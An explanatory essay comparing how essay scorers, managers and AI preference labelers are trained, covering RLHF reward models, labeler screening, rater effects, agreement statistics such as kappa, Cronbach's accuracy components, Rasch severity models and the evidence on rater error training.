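# What essay scoring and performance appraisal teach about training AI preference labelers

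## Who rates, and how raters are trained

Rater training prepares people to judge work that can't be marked with an answer key. Testing companies train the people who score essays, and many employers train managers to appraise their staff. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train people to choose the better of two model answers, and use those choices to shape later models. This work is called preference annotation, and the people who do it are called labelers or annotators. Here, "rater" means anyone who does one of these three jobs. Researchers in education and work psychology have studied for decades what rater training does and doesn't change. Labelers go through much the same exercises, but the older findings may not hold for them because both the people and the judgments they make are different.

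### Three working days

An essay scorer in a large testing programme begins her shift with a short test. She scores a handful of essays for which experts have already agreed target scores, and she must come close enough to those scores before she may start work. Then, for each essay in her queue, she consults the rubric, a written description of what earns each score, and enters a number, say from 1 to 6. Some essays in the queue also have target scores, but she cannot tell which. A scoring leader re-scores part of her work and discusses discrepancies with her. ETS (2010), the American testing organisation behind the GRE, looks for scoring leaders among experienced raters who score consistently well and would make good mentors.

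A manager rates once or twice a year, between other duties. In an invented but ordinary case, the head of a dispatch office has eight staff and a form to fill in for each. Working from memory and some notes, he gives one employee marks from 1 to 5 for reliability, initiative and a few other qualities, and writes a paragraph to support them. Nobody else saw most of her work that year, so no second rater can check his marks. He also has to give her the result in person and keep working with her, and her bonus may depend on the marks.

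*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes its labeling protocol in unusual detail. Sixteen people, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same question. Each labeler saw the question at the top of the page and the two reports side by side under neutral names. Labelers first noted what the question asked for, then read each report through without comparing them. On a second reading, they compared the reports on four criteria: whether the report answered the question, how useful it was, how complete, and how coherent. They then had to choose one report, with no ties allowed, and give their main reason in one to three sentences. The researchers suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any comparison that took less than three. They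 capped the day at 30 pairs, which would take five to seven and a half hours at the suggested pace.

### From a label to a model's behaviour

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual RLHF process in four steps. First, people rank model outputs. Second, the developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they use the results to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to answers it predicts people would prefer. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

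The third step has a simple mathematical core. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to answer A. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained their reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts the labeler's choice:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

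Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.

The formula shows why an error that labelers share does more harm than scattered errors. If labelers make careless slips in no particular direction, the predicted odds move towards even, but the better answer stays ahead on average. If they all favor length, and pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 times in 100, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. More labels from the same people only make that estimate more precise, and reinforcement learning then rewards padding.

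A preference-trained model can depend on the judgments of a small number of people. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model trained on these comparisons then scored answers in 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The labelers apparently had similar preferences, though this test cannot distinguish shared good judgment from shared mistakes. Poor instructions can cause such mistakes, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, warns that unclear guidance can introduce a systematic bias into the labels and then into the model.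 Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still pass on the labelers' errors.

### The training sequence

Essay scorers have the most settled routine. They start with the rubric for the specific item because, according to ETS, "content knowledge alone is not sufficient". The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that gave a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details in clear support. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this raised agreement between raters by up to 30%. After the rubric, scorers study sample essays that show what each score looks like, score practice essays and take a certification test.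 Once scoring begins, they take a shorter test before each shift and are checked with hidden essays that have target scores. If a scorer misses too many of these targets, the programme may retrain her, re-score her work or dismiss her.

Managers get looser training than essay raters, and it varies widely between employers. Many get little more than a briefing on the form and the rating scale. Some attend a workshop where they rate the same imaginary employees and hear how their ratings compare with those of experts, which is the core of what psychologists call frame-of-reference training. Some firms also hold calibration meetings, where managers compare their proposed ratings and argue about the differences. Few managers have to pass a qualifying test, and hidden checks on their ratings are nearly impossible because an employer can't add a fictional subordinate to a manager's team.

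InstructGPT set the early pattern for hiring and training labelers. OpenAI recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and screened the candidates. The researchers labeled a set of outputs themselves, then checked whether candidates flagged the same passages as sensitive and ranked answers in the same order. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate requests and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Those selected received an onboarding course, detailed written instructions and access to a shared chat room where researchers answered questions.

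Two details complicate that picture. First, the instructions changed during the project, and so did the order of priorities. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a labeler whose choices shifted between the two may have been following instructions. Second, Ouyang and colleagues hired another group from the same vendors without a screening test, to see whether outsiders also liked the model. Members of that group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. These figures do not support the idea that screening made labelers more alike, though this was not an experiment on screening, and agreement is not the same as accuracy (closeness to the target scores).

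Current protocols look more like essay scoring. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes a project in which labelers compared pairs of reports. Every labeler first judged 20 practice pairs with "gold" labels, the project's term for target scores, which the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. Labelers had to match at least 80% of these labels and then discuss their answers with the lead annotator. The guideline gave good and bad signs for each of the four criteria, set an order of priority for when the criteria conflicted, and warned against favouring a report for its length, formatting or number of citations.

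Other projects used the same 80% pass mark. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between AI-generated images, required annotators to judge 16 of 20 pairs correctly, with the pairs drawn from a set labeled by 20 professional artists. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used a ten-item test with an 80% pass mark, then a calibration round, for students who checked questions for a benchmark of AI tutors. This is a different kind of labeling from preference annotation. The project also used a screening survey and a quiz with an 80% pass mark for 24 workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific.

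A 20-item test can't reliably separate good labelers from weak ones. If all pairs were equally hard, a labeler who matches the gold labels 70% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in four, and one who matches them 80% of the time would fail more than one time in three. Quality control therefore has to depend largely on monitoring labelers after the test. In the report-comparison project, 5% of each batch consisted of gold pairs, and a labeler who fell below 80% on them "across a sliding window of 50 items" had to stop and retrain. This rule is ambiguous. If it means 50 gold pairs, a labeler at the daily limit needs 33 working days to fill the window. If it means 50 items of any sort, the window holds only two or three gold pairs, and a single miss is enough to fail. The gold pairs also came from the calibration set, so labelers may have recognised them. In addition,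 at least three people judged every pair, and the lead annotator audited a random 2% of the finished labels.

Some preference projects don't train raters towards a target. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would rather receive, and the instructions deliberately did not say whether a more personal answer was better. Because there was no right answer to teach, the researchers relied on attention checks and similar filters, and discarded 151 of 972 judgments.

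### What goes wrong in ratings

Raters disagree partly by chance and partly in patterns that come from the rater rather than the work. Testing specialists call these patterns rater effects, and four of them matter most for what follows.

| Rater effect | What the rater does | With an essay | With a model answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (opposite: leniency) | Scores lower than other raters, whatever the quality | Gives a 3 wherever colleagues give a 4 | Gives 5 out of 7 to answers that others rate 6 |
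| Halo | Lets an overall impression, or one feature, colour the ratings of separate qualities | Marks the argument up because the prose is fluent | Rates a confident, well-formatted answer as accurate despite a wrong date |
| Central tendency | Overuses the middle of the scale | Gives 3s and 4s out of 6, even to a brilliant essay | Stays between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale |
| Drift | Changes over time in applying the same standard | Accepts in May, as a 4, an essay that would have earned a 3 in March | Stops marking down padding after the first few hundred answers |

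Some people who rate AI output show severity and central tendency. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalyzed an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters had scored news summaries, most of them written by models, on four seven-point scales. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the summary. Most raters were close to average in severity. Three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Some of these estimates rest on few ratings, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the work as a proof of concept. Most raters also gave a great many 7s, which could mean that the summaries were good or that the raters could not tell the upper scores apart.

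Testing specialists use "drift" in two senses. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) uses it to mean a change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria, which the test raters take before a shift is partly meant to control. The Center for Assessment uses it to mean a difference in scores between two groups of raters who scored the same responses on different occasions. In the table, drift has the first meaning.

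### Different people, different judgments

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the fullest account of how the two labor pools differ. Testing companies employ very large numbers of highly trained scorers, many of them career scorers, and some research has found few large rater effects in such pools. A careless scorer there adds noise but doesn't shift the scores as a whole, because nearly everyone else applies the rubric the same way. AI developers often recruit through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or through annotation companies that hire subject experts for temporary projects. These pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few raters with strong habits can seriously distort the labels.

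Simple arithmetic supports the point about size. With 16 labelers and three judgments per pair, each labeler judges nearly one pair in five. In a pool of a thousand scorers with two readings per essay, each scorer reads one essay in 500. Two other labelers can outvote one with an unusual habit, unless they share it. The point about training and motivation is harder to settle because the paper argues it from the literature and does not compare the two pools directly. The distinction between the pools is also less clear than it sounds. *Systems and Methods for Computer-Based Training of Crowd-Sourced Raters* (Attali, 2020), a patent from ETS, describes a way to train essay raters chosen without regard to experience. The 16 report labelers, who had master's degrees and daily limits, were rather better prepared than the word "crowdworker" suggests.

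Essay scorers also know the prompt in advance. Hundreds or thousands of candidates answer it, so trainers can prepare examples specifically for it. InstructGPT's labelers worked with requests typed by OpenAI's customers, which ranged from brainstorming and fiction to summaries and factual questions, and had to infer what each customer wanted. Researchers told them to skip a request if the task was very unclear. No set of worked examples covers such a range, so the guidelines have to give general principles and leave labelers to apply them. Some essay programmes partly resemble this, because they train scorers on one or a few model prompts and then have them score essays on new ones.

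An essay scorer or a manager gives a number, while a preference labeler usually picks a winner. A severe labeler and a lenient one can pick the same winner every time, so some habits that distort scores may not affect preference labels. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, reports figures for both kinds of judgment. When annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Annotators who compared pairs varied less, though their share of ties still ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Frequent ties look rather like another form of central tendency, and annotators who declared more of them agreed less with the group's consensus.

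## How rater error and rater accuracy are measured

A rater can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Suppose experts give three answers target scores of 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and two raters then score the same answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Exact matches | Average squared gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 4 | 6 | | | |
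| Rater A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 of 3 | 4.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Rater B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 of 3 | 2.7 | 2 of 3 |

Rater A scores every answer two points higher than the experts do, so she never matches them but puts all three pairs in the right order. Rater B matches the experts on one answer and has a smaller average error, but he ranks the worst answer above the middle one. A testing programme that reports raw scores has some reason to prefer B, at least until A starts subtracting two points from her scores. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better should prefer A. If a training course turned a rater like A into one like B, its organisers could truthfully report that exact matches had risen from none to a third, even though the rater now put one pair in the wrong order.

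### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. It needs no experts, which is why so many labeling projects report it. But raters agree partly by luck, and the most common correction for luck is a statistic called Cohen's kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives the formula in a general version for any number of raters:

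kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as she usually does. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Researchers commonly consider a value above 0.6 high.

Kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two labelers check 100 answers for harmful content. Both pass 90 answers, both flag 2, and they split on the other 8, four each way. They agree 92% of the time. But each labeler passes 94% of the answers, and labels assigned at random at that rate would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, of the time, so kappa is only 0.29. In a second batch of 100, where harmful answers are common, both pass 46, both flag 46, and they again split on 8, four each way. Agreement is still 92%, but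 chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* reports that clinicians and researchers have long complained about results like the first one. The low kappa is still informative. At least one labeler flagged each of ten answers in the first batch, but both flagged only two of them, which is poor if the job is to find harmful answers. Comparing kappas from different batches, however, can mislead. A team's kappa may fall from 0.84 to 0.29 after a training course simply because the second batch had fewer harmful answers.

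This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels. If the software shuffles which answer appears on the left and allows no ties, each labeler picks the left side about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Under those assumptions, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened labelers would be a kappa of about 0.45.

Plain kappa is poorly suited to scores on a scale because it treats a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 6. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual version, with quadratic weights, squares each gap between the two raters' scores, divides the average squared gap by the average expected by chance, and subtracts the result from one. The choice between plain and weighted kappa matters even in the three-answer example. Measured against the experts, B looks better on plain kappa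 (exactly 0, against −0.29 for A), but A looks better on quadratically weighted kappa (0.57, against 0.50 for B).

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* describes an oddity in the weighted version. When a scale has an odd number of points, say five, and one rater gives as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s, weighted kappa does not depend on how often the two raters agree on the middle score. They could agree on 500 more 3s without changing it, which is a problem for anyone checking whether raters share a habit of giving 3s.

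No agreement statistic, corrected or not, can show which raters are right, since raters can share a mistake.

### Four ways to miss a target

Measuring accuracy requires target scores. A later section discusses whether the experts who set them should be trusted. For preference labels, accuracy can simply be the share of gold pairs that a labeler gets right. A rater who scores several criteria can be wrong in several ways, and a single accuracy figure mixes them together.

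Cronbach (1954) worked this out with algebra in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a much-cited article the next year. He was writing about studies in which one person guessed another's questionnaire answers and psychologists treated the closeness of the guesses as a measure of empathy. Researchers on performance appraisal later borrowed his method, replacing the questionnaire answers with expert ratings.

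For one rater, the gap d is her rating minus the target for a given answer on a given criterion. D is the average of all her gaps, D(answer) is her average gap on one answer, and D(criterion) is her average gap on one criterion. The average of d² splits exactly into four parts. Cronbach wrote the ratings and targets out separately and summed over criteria instead of averaging, but the parts are the same.

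For example, a rater and a group of experts score two answers for accuracy and clarity. The experts give answer P, which is fluent but has factual mistakes, a 3 for accuracy and a 7 for clarity. They give answer Q a 6 for accuracy and a 5 for clarity. The rater gives P a 6 and a 7, and gives Q two 6s. Her scores differ from the experts' by 3, 0, 0 and 1, so the average squared gap is 2.5.

| Component | Term | What the rater misjudges | In the example |
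|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | D² | The general level of the scores | 1.00 |
| Differential elevation | average of (D(answer) − D)² | How the answers compare overall | 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy | average of (D(criterion) − D)² | How the whole group does on one criterion compared with another | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | average of (d − D(answer) − D(criterion) + D)² | The particular strengths and weaknesses of each answer | 1.00 |

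Two of the names are misleading, because a larger value always means a larger error.

The experts' averages are 5 for P and 5.5 for Q, so they rank Q first, but the rater's averages are 6.5 and 6, so she ranks P first. Differential elevation, the component that causes this reversal, makes up only a tenth of her total error. Training her to stop scoring too high would remove 40% of the error, but she would still rank P first.

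The component that matters therefore depends on how the ratings will be used. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, links differential elevation to decisions such as choosing which employee to promote, and stereotype accuracy to deciding what training a whole group needs. He considers differential accuracy the most important because research and feedback to individual employees depend on it. A preference label looks most like the promotion decision, since the labeler picks one whole answer over another. If the same labeler also scores each answer for accuracy and clarity, those scores need differential accuracy as well.

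Cronbach had a practical reason for dividing accuracy into components. In one study he discusses, group leaders seemed better than other members at predicting what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. He objected that the leaders might only have used the right part of the percentage scale more often. In another study, judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real figures, and the poorest judges' 0.56. After the experimenters told them how hard a few of the items were, the averages rose to 0.77 and 0.73. This information nearly closed the gap, though the task did not require judges to tell one person from another. A short briefing might improve labelers' accuracy in the same way, and the improvement would be easy to mistake for better judgment.

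*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), a dissertation that compared several kinds of training, concluded that the components in many cases obscured the underlying patterns of accuracy.

### Borman's correlation, and the price of bold scores

Borman (1979), in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness*, argued for a simpler index, the correlation between a rater's scores for a set of people on a single criterion and those people's target scores. He favored it because we usually want to know how well a rater can put people in order. In the opening example, A's correlation with the experts is 1.0 and B's is 0.5. Confusingly, Borman also called this differential accuracy, although unlike Cronbach's measure, it does not first remove the rater's overall view of each person.

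Borman's experiment shows how much work it can take to produce target scores. He had scripts written for 16 short scenes in which a recruiter interviews a candidate or a manager talks to a problem employee, each designed to show set levels of skill. Actors performed the scenes on videotape. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and rated the tapes, and their average ratings became the targets. For most criteria, these targets tracked the intended levels closely, with a median correlation of 0.91. Then 146 students rated the tapes. Students who rated recruiters accurately tended to rate managers accurately too, but the correlation was only moderate (0.46). Borman also cites an earlier study in which the overall squared-distance measure correlated only 0.25 with differential accuracy, so two researchers could easily have identified different people as good judges if each used a different one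 of these measures.

The two measures part company most clearly over how widely a rater spreads her scores. Apart from elevation, each of Cronbach's components has the form

error = s² + t² − 2rst

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the rater's scores, t is the spread of the targets, and r is the correlation between them. Cronbach discusses a teacher who estimates her pupils' IQs, which she knows have a standard deviation of 16. Suppose her estimates correlate 0.40 with the real values. If she spreads them as widely as the real IQs, the formula gives an error of 307. If she calls every pupil average, the error is 256. The best she can do is a spread of 0.40 × 16, or 6.4 points, for an error of 215. She has some genuine insight into her pupils, and if she scores as boldly as the facts seem to call for, she does worse than someone with none.

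Borman's correlation would be 0.40 at either spread, so it would not show the difference. A trainer who looked only at the spread might conclude that the more accurate version of this teacher has a central tendency error.

### Taking severity out of a score

Most essays in a testing programme have no target score, but raters' workloads often overlap. The many-facet Rasch model uses the overlap to estimate how severe each rater is. In the version that Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, take as their starting point, the equation is

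log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. Every term on the right is in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. The threshold for k is the quality at which scores k and k−1 are equally likely, given an average rater and an average criterion.

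Suppose an essay has a quality of 1 logit, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the scale runs from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. For a rater of average severity (0), the right-hand side equals 3 for the step from 1 to 2, 1 for the step from 2 to 3, and −1 for the step from 3 to 4. The value of 1 for the middle step means that a 3 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 2. If a rater with a severity of 2 logits scores the same essay, each of the three values drops by 2.

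| Chance of each score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 2.98 |
| Severity 2 | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% | 2.02 |

The essay has lost almost a full point because of who read it. A difference of 2 logits is not far-fetched, since Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, found a range of 4.26 logits among trained scorers of a German-language test. Once a programme has estimated each rater's severity, it can allow for it and report the estimated quality instead of the raw score. (Much of this trouble disappears when one rater compares two essays, as a later section explains.)

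Severity in this sense is relative to the other raters. Analysts usually set the average rater's severity to zero, as Eckes did, so a pool in which everyone is too lenient toward padded answers will look normal. This is a serious gap for AI developers because shared errors harm a reward model. Anchoring the scale to target scores would help, but that again requires having them.

The basic equation also uses the same thresholds for all raters, so it has no term for central tendency. Eckes and Jin used an extended model that multiplies the thresholds by a number specific to each rater. If that number is 2 for the average rater above, the thresholds become −4, 0 and 4, and the chance that the essay gets a 4 falls from 21% to about 4%. In one of their two sets of writing scores, severity and central tendency were only moderately related, and in the other they were unrelated. Central tendency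 also changed examinees' rank order, so correcting for severity alone would have left some of them ranked wrongly.

Thresholds can reveal a faulty scale even where raters agree. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the same equation to nine language models that had rated social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on the item about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic), but the thresholds for that item were out of order, which means a higher answer category did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment.

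### Do error patterns reveal inaccurate raters?

Target scores are expensive, so an organization might instead look for bad raters in the pattern of their ratings. It might flag a manager who gives everyone a 4, or a labeler whose scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness always rise and fall together. This works only if raters who show more halo, leniency or restriction of range (the statistical sign of central tendency) are also less accurate.

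In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) combined ten studies, with 1,096 participants in all, that had measured both rater error and accuracy. The average correlation between the error measures and Cronbach's four accuracy measures was 0.05. They also found no sign that error measures work in some settings and fail in others. After statistical corrections, the 90th percentile of the correlations was only 0.11. They advised against using error measures as a stand-in for accuracy.

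Suppose a labeling company retrains the half of its workforce with the worst error patterns. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 52 of every 100 people it picks would belong to the less accurate half. Random selection would give 50. At a correlation of 0.11, the figure is between 53 and 54.

Each error measure depends on an assumption about what the ratings ought to look like, and that assumption is often false for the particular items rated. A high average may mean a lenient rater or a good batch of answers. Scores that move together may be a sign of halo, but qualities often do go together, as when a careful writer is both accurate and clear. A narrow range of scores can be the right response to weak evidence, as in Cronbach's example of the teacher.

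A rater's habits can also change from one task to another. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, scored 146 student raters for halo, restriction of range and leniency on two jobs. Halo and restriction of range were reasonably consistent across the jobs, but leniency was not. A labeler who seems to rate poems leniently may not rate code leniently.

Ten studies from the 1980s and before, none of which involved AI labelers, can't settle the question for preference annotation. A severity estimate from a Rasch model is also a better measure than a raw average, because it adjusts for the quality of the work each rater happened to get. Still, there is no good reason to think that monitoring labelers only through their share of ties, average score or use of the top category identifies the inaccurate ones. Hidden gold items test accuracy directly, and error patterns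 are more useful afterwards, as a clue to why someone is missing the gold labels. Similarly, a drop in halo after a training course doesn't show that raters have become more accurate, so an evaluation of the course needs to test accuracy separately.

### How much of a rating belongs to the rater?

Another approach is to measure how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from the raters. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two groups of more than 2,000 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates had rated each manager, and the managers had also rated themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one group and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. An earlier analysis by Mount and colleagues put the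 raters' share at 72%, according to Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*.

The share is smaller but still large across a wider range of settings. Eckes cites Hoyt and Kerns's review of 79 studies, in which differences between raters, including their reactions to particular people, made up 37% of the variance on average. The figure was 49% for qualities that the rater had to infer, such as overall achievement or a personality trait.

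More raters per item help a good deal if their quirks are independent. In the first group of managers, performance accounts for about 22% of the variance in one rater's scores, leaving aside the small part that comes from the rater's position in the company. Averaging three raters cuts the variance from their quirks and from random error to a third, which raises performance's share to about 46%. Three labelers per pair should bring some benefit of the same kind, but these percentages come from managers' scores and can't be used to estimate its size for preference labels.

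Researchers disagree about how much of the rater-related variance in ratings is error. Schmidt and colleagues treat all of it as error. Reviews put the correlation between two supervisors who rate the same employee at about 0.52, which on this view means that nearly half the variance in supervisors' ratings is worthless. Murphy and DeShon reply that supervisors may differ because they know different things. One sees the employee with clients and the other sees her run the warehouse, and both may be right. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues tried to measure how much this disagreement matters for reliability. In their two samples of supervisor ratings, more than 49% of the variance was related to the rater and more than 27% to general performance. When they counted even a moderate part of the rater-related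 variance as real information, the reliability of the ratings rose close to the levels that psychologists usually accept. They could not tell from their data how large that part was, so they borrowed an estimate from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do exercises.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that people in the same role, such as two subordinates, share a view of the manager, and that earlier analyses had counted this shared view as part of the individual rater's effect. In their model, the rater's role accounted for 22% of the variance, compared with about 7% in Scullen's analysis, and general performance accounted for only 3.5%. They used some of the same data as Mount and colleagues. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, criticise the statistical methods on both sides. The estimates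 depend so heavily on the model that it would be unwise to quote any one of them as the share of a rating that is due to the rater.

In some fields, such as healthcare and workplace safety, two raters commonly watch the same person at the same time. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional estimates of 0.8 or a little more for the reliability of such ratings. That is far above the 0.52 for ordinary supervisors, which suggests, but does not prove, that supervisors disagree partly because they have seen different things. Labelers who compare the same two answers have seen the same text, but they bring different knowledge to it. If one of three labelers is a pharmacist and rejects an answer because it gives the wrong dose, her objection adds to the rater variance just as a careless slip would.

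## Warning raters about common biases

The most direct way to train raters is to tell them about common rating mistakes and ask them to avoid these. Psychologists call this rater error training. Its main target is halo, which Thorndike (1920) described in ratings of employees at two large industrial companies. Marks for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were so closely correlated that he doubted the raters could tell these qualities apart. He found the same pattern when superiors rated army officers.

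Trainers long assumed that raters who showed less halo and leniency would also be more accurate. But *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three studies of error training published before 1981 had measured accuracy.

### What the trainer says

The simplest version is a short lecture. The trainer defines halo, shows a chart on which one employee has nearly the same mark for everything, and tells raters not to cluster their marks like that. For leniency, the chart shows most of the marks at the top of the scale, and the trainer asks for something closer to a bell curve.

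*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, a master's thesis by Pulakos (1983), includes the full script of a longer version. She modelled it on a workshop for managers that Latham, Wexley and Pursell had developed in 1975. The trainer first misleads the group by saying that the manager on the first videotape is a very good interviewer. On a seven-point scale, experts had given him 3.3 for controlling the interview and 3.7 for rapport, but between 5.7 and 6.1 for resolving conflict, motivating the subordinate and developing him. The trainees rate the manager, and the trainer writes their marks on a flipchart beside their names. He then picks out the people who gave high marks for everything, asks them why, and explains that this is halo. He tells them that "people are not typically all good or all bad", and the group discusses how to avoid the error, for example by looking for both strengths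 and weaknesses.

The trainer then explains central tendency. After a second tape, he covers leniency and the contrast effect, which means judging someone against the last person rated. Under the script, he cannot mention the experts' scores, so trainees learn what faulty ratings look like but not what the right ratings were.

Even halo did not always decrease with training. In the studies that Pulakos reviews, a short lecture reduced it among managers, but lectures to students and a two-hour group discussion did not. Latham's workshop had the most consistent results.

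### Less halo without more accuracy

In *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error on Reliability and Validity*, Borman (1975) gave 90 low- and middle-level managers a lecture that explained halo and advised them against it. Halo fell, but the validity of their ratings showed no clear change. This was weak evidence about accuracy because, as Stamoulis points out, the target scores came from the same managers' ratings before the lecture. If those ratings contained halo, the targets did too.

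In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) randomly assigned 123 students to one of five rating forms, with or without training, and had them rate videotaped actors performing two jobs. The training reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs, and did not improve accuracy.

Bernardin and Pence (1980), as Stamoulis recounts, found that students given error training rated further from the target scores than untrained students did. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) later trained university supervisors, and the correlation between the supervisors' ratings and the target scores fell after error training. These raters supervised staff, so the problem was not confined to inexperienced students.

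### Pulakos's four groups

None of this showed whether error training was worse than another use of the same time. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27. One group had error training. Another had accuracy training, which taught the meaning of each criterion and what good and bad performance on it looked like (an early form of frame-of-reference training). A third group's training combined the main elements of both, and the fourth group had no training. Every training session lasted an hour and a half and used the same two practice tapes. The students then rated six more managers, each talking with a problem subordinate, on five criteria. The tapes and the experts' target scores came from Borman.

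| Training | Average distance from target | Correlation with target | Excess halo | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Distance and leniency are measured in points on the seven-point scale. Excess halo is how much more closely a student's marks for different criteria moved together than the experts' did, so zero is ideal. Pulakos transformed the correlations with the target before averaging them, and the table shows the averages converted back to ordinary correlations.

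Error training removed nearly all the excess halo, but it had no significant effect on leniency and did not bring the marks significantly closer to the target scores. Accuracy training left most of the halo in place, but it corrected the leniency and brought the marks significantly closer to the target scores. A trainer who measured only halo would have wrongly chosen error training.

Students with error training did significantly better on the correlation measure of accuracy than students with none, although the thesis abstract says that error training had no effect on accuracy and Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, repeats that it had "virtually no effect". Correlation is also closer than distance, the other measure, to what a preference label needs. The finding that both kinds of training together did worse than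 accuracy training alone holds only for correlation, since the difference in distance (0.92 versus 1.06) was not significant.

The comparison with the untrained group is flawed, however, because students in the error-training group had rated two tapes and discussed their marks before the test, while the untrained students had no practice. The practice, rather than the warning, may have helped the trained students.

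In an experiment, Stamoulis gave 129 students half an hour of error training, frame-of-reference training or a control session. All three groups watched the same example tapes, practised on the same three interviews and discussed their ratings, but the control group's lesson was about job satisfaction. He then measured the four components of error that Cronbach had defined. Of the three groups, the error-trained students were the most accurate in the general level of their marks, with an error of 0.41 against 0.63 for the control group. But they were the least accurate in judging each interviewer's particular strengths and weaknesses, with an error of 0.71 against 0.56 for the control group.

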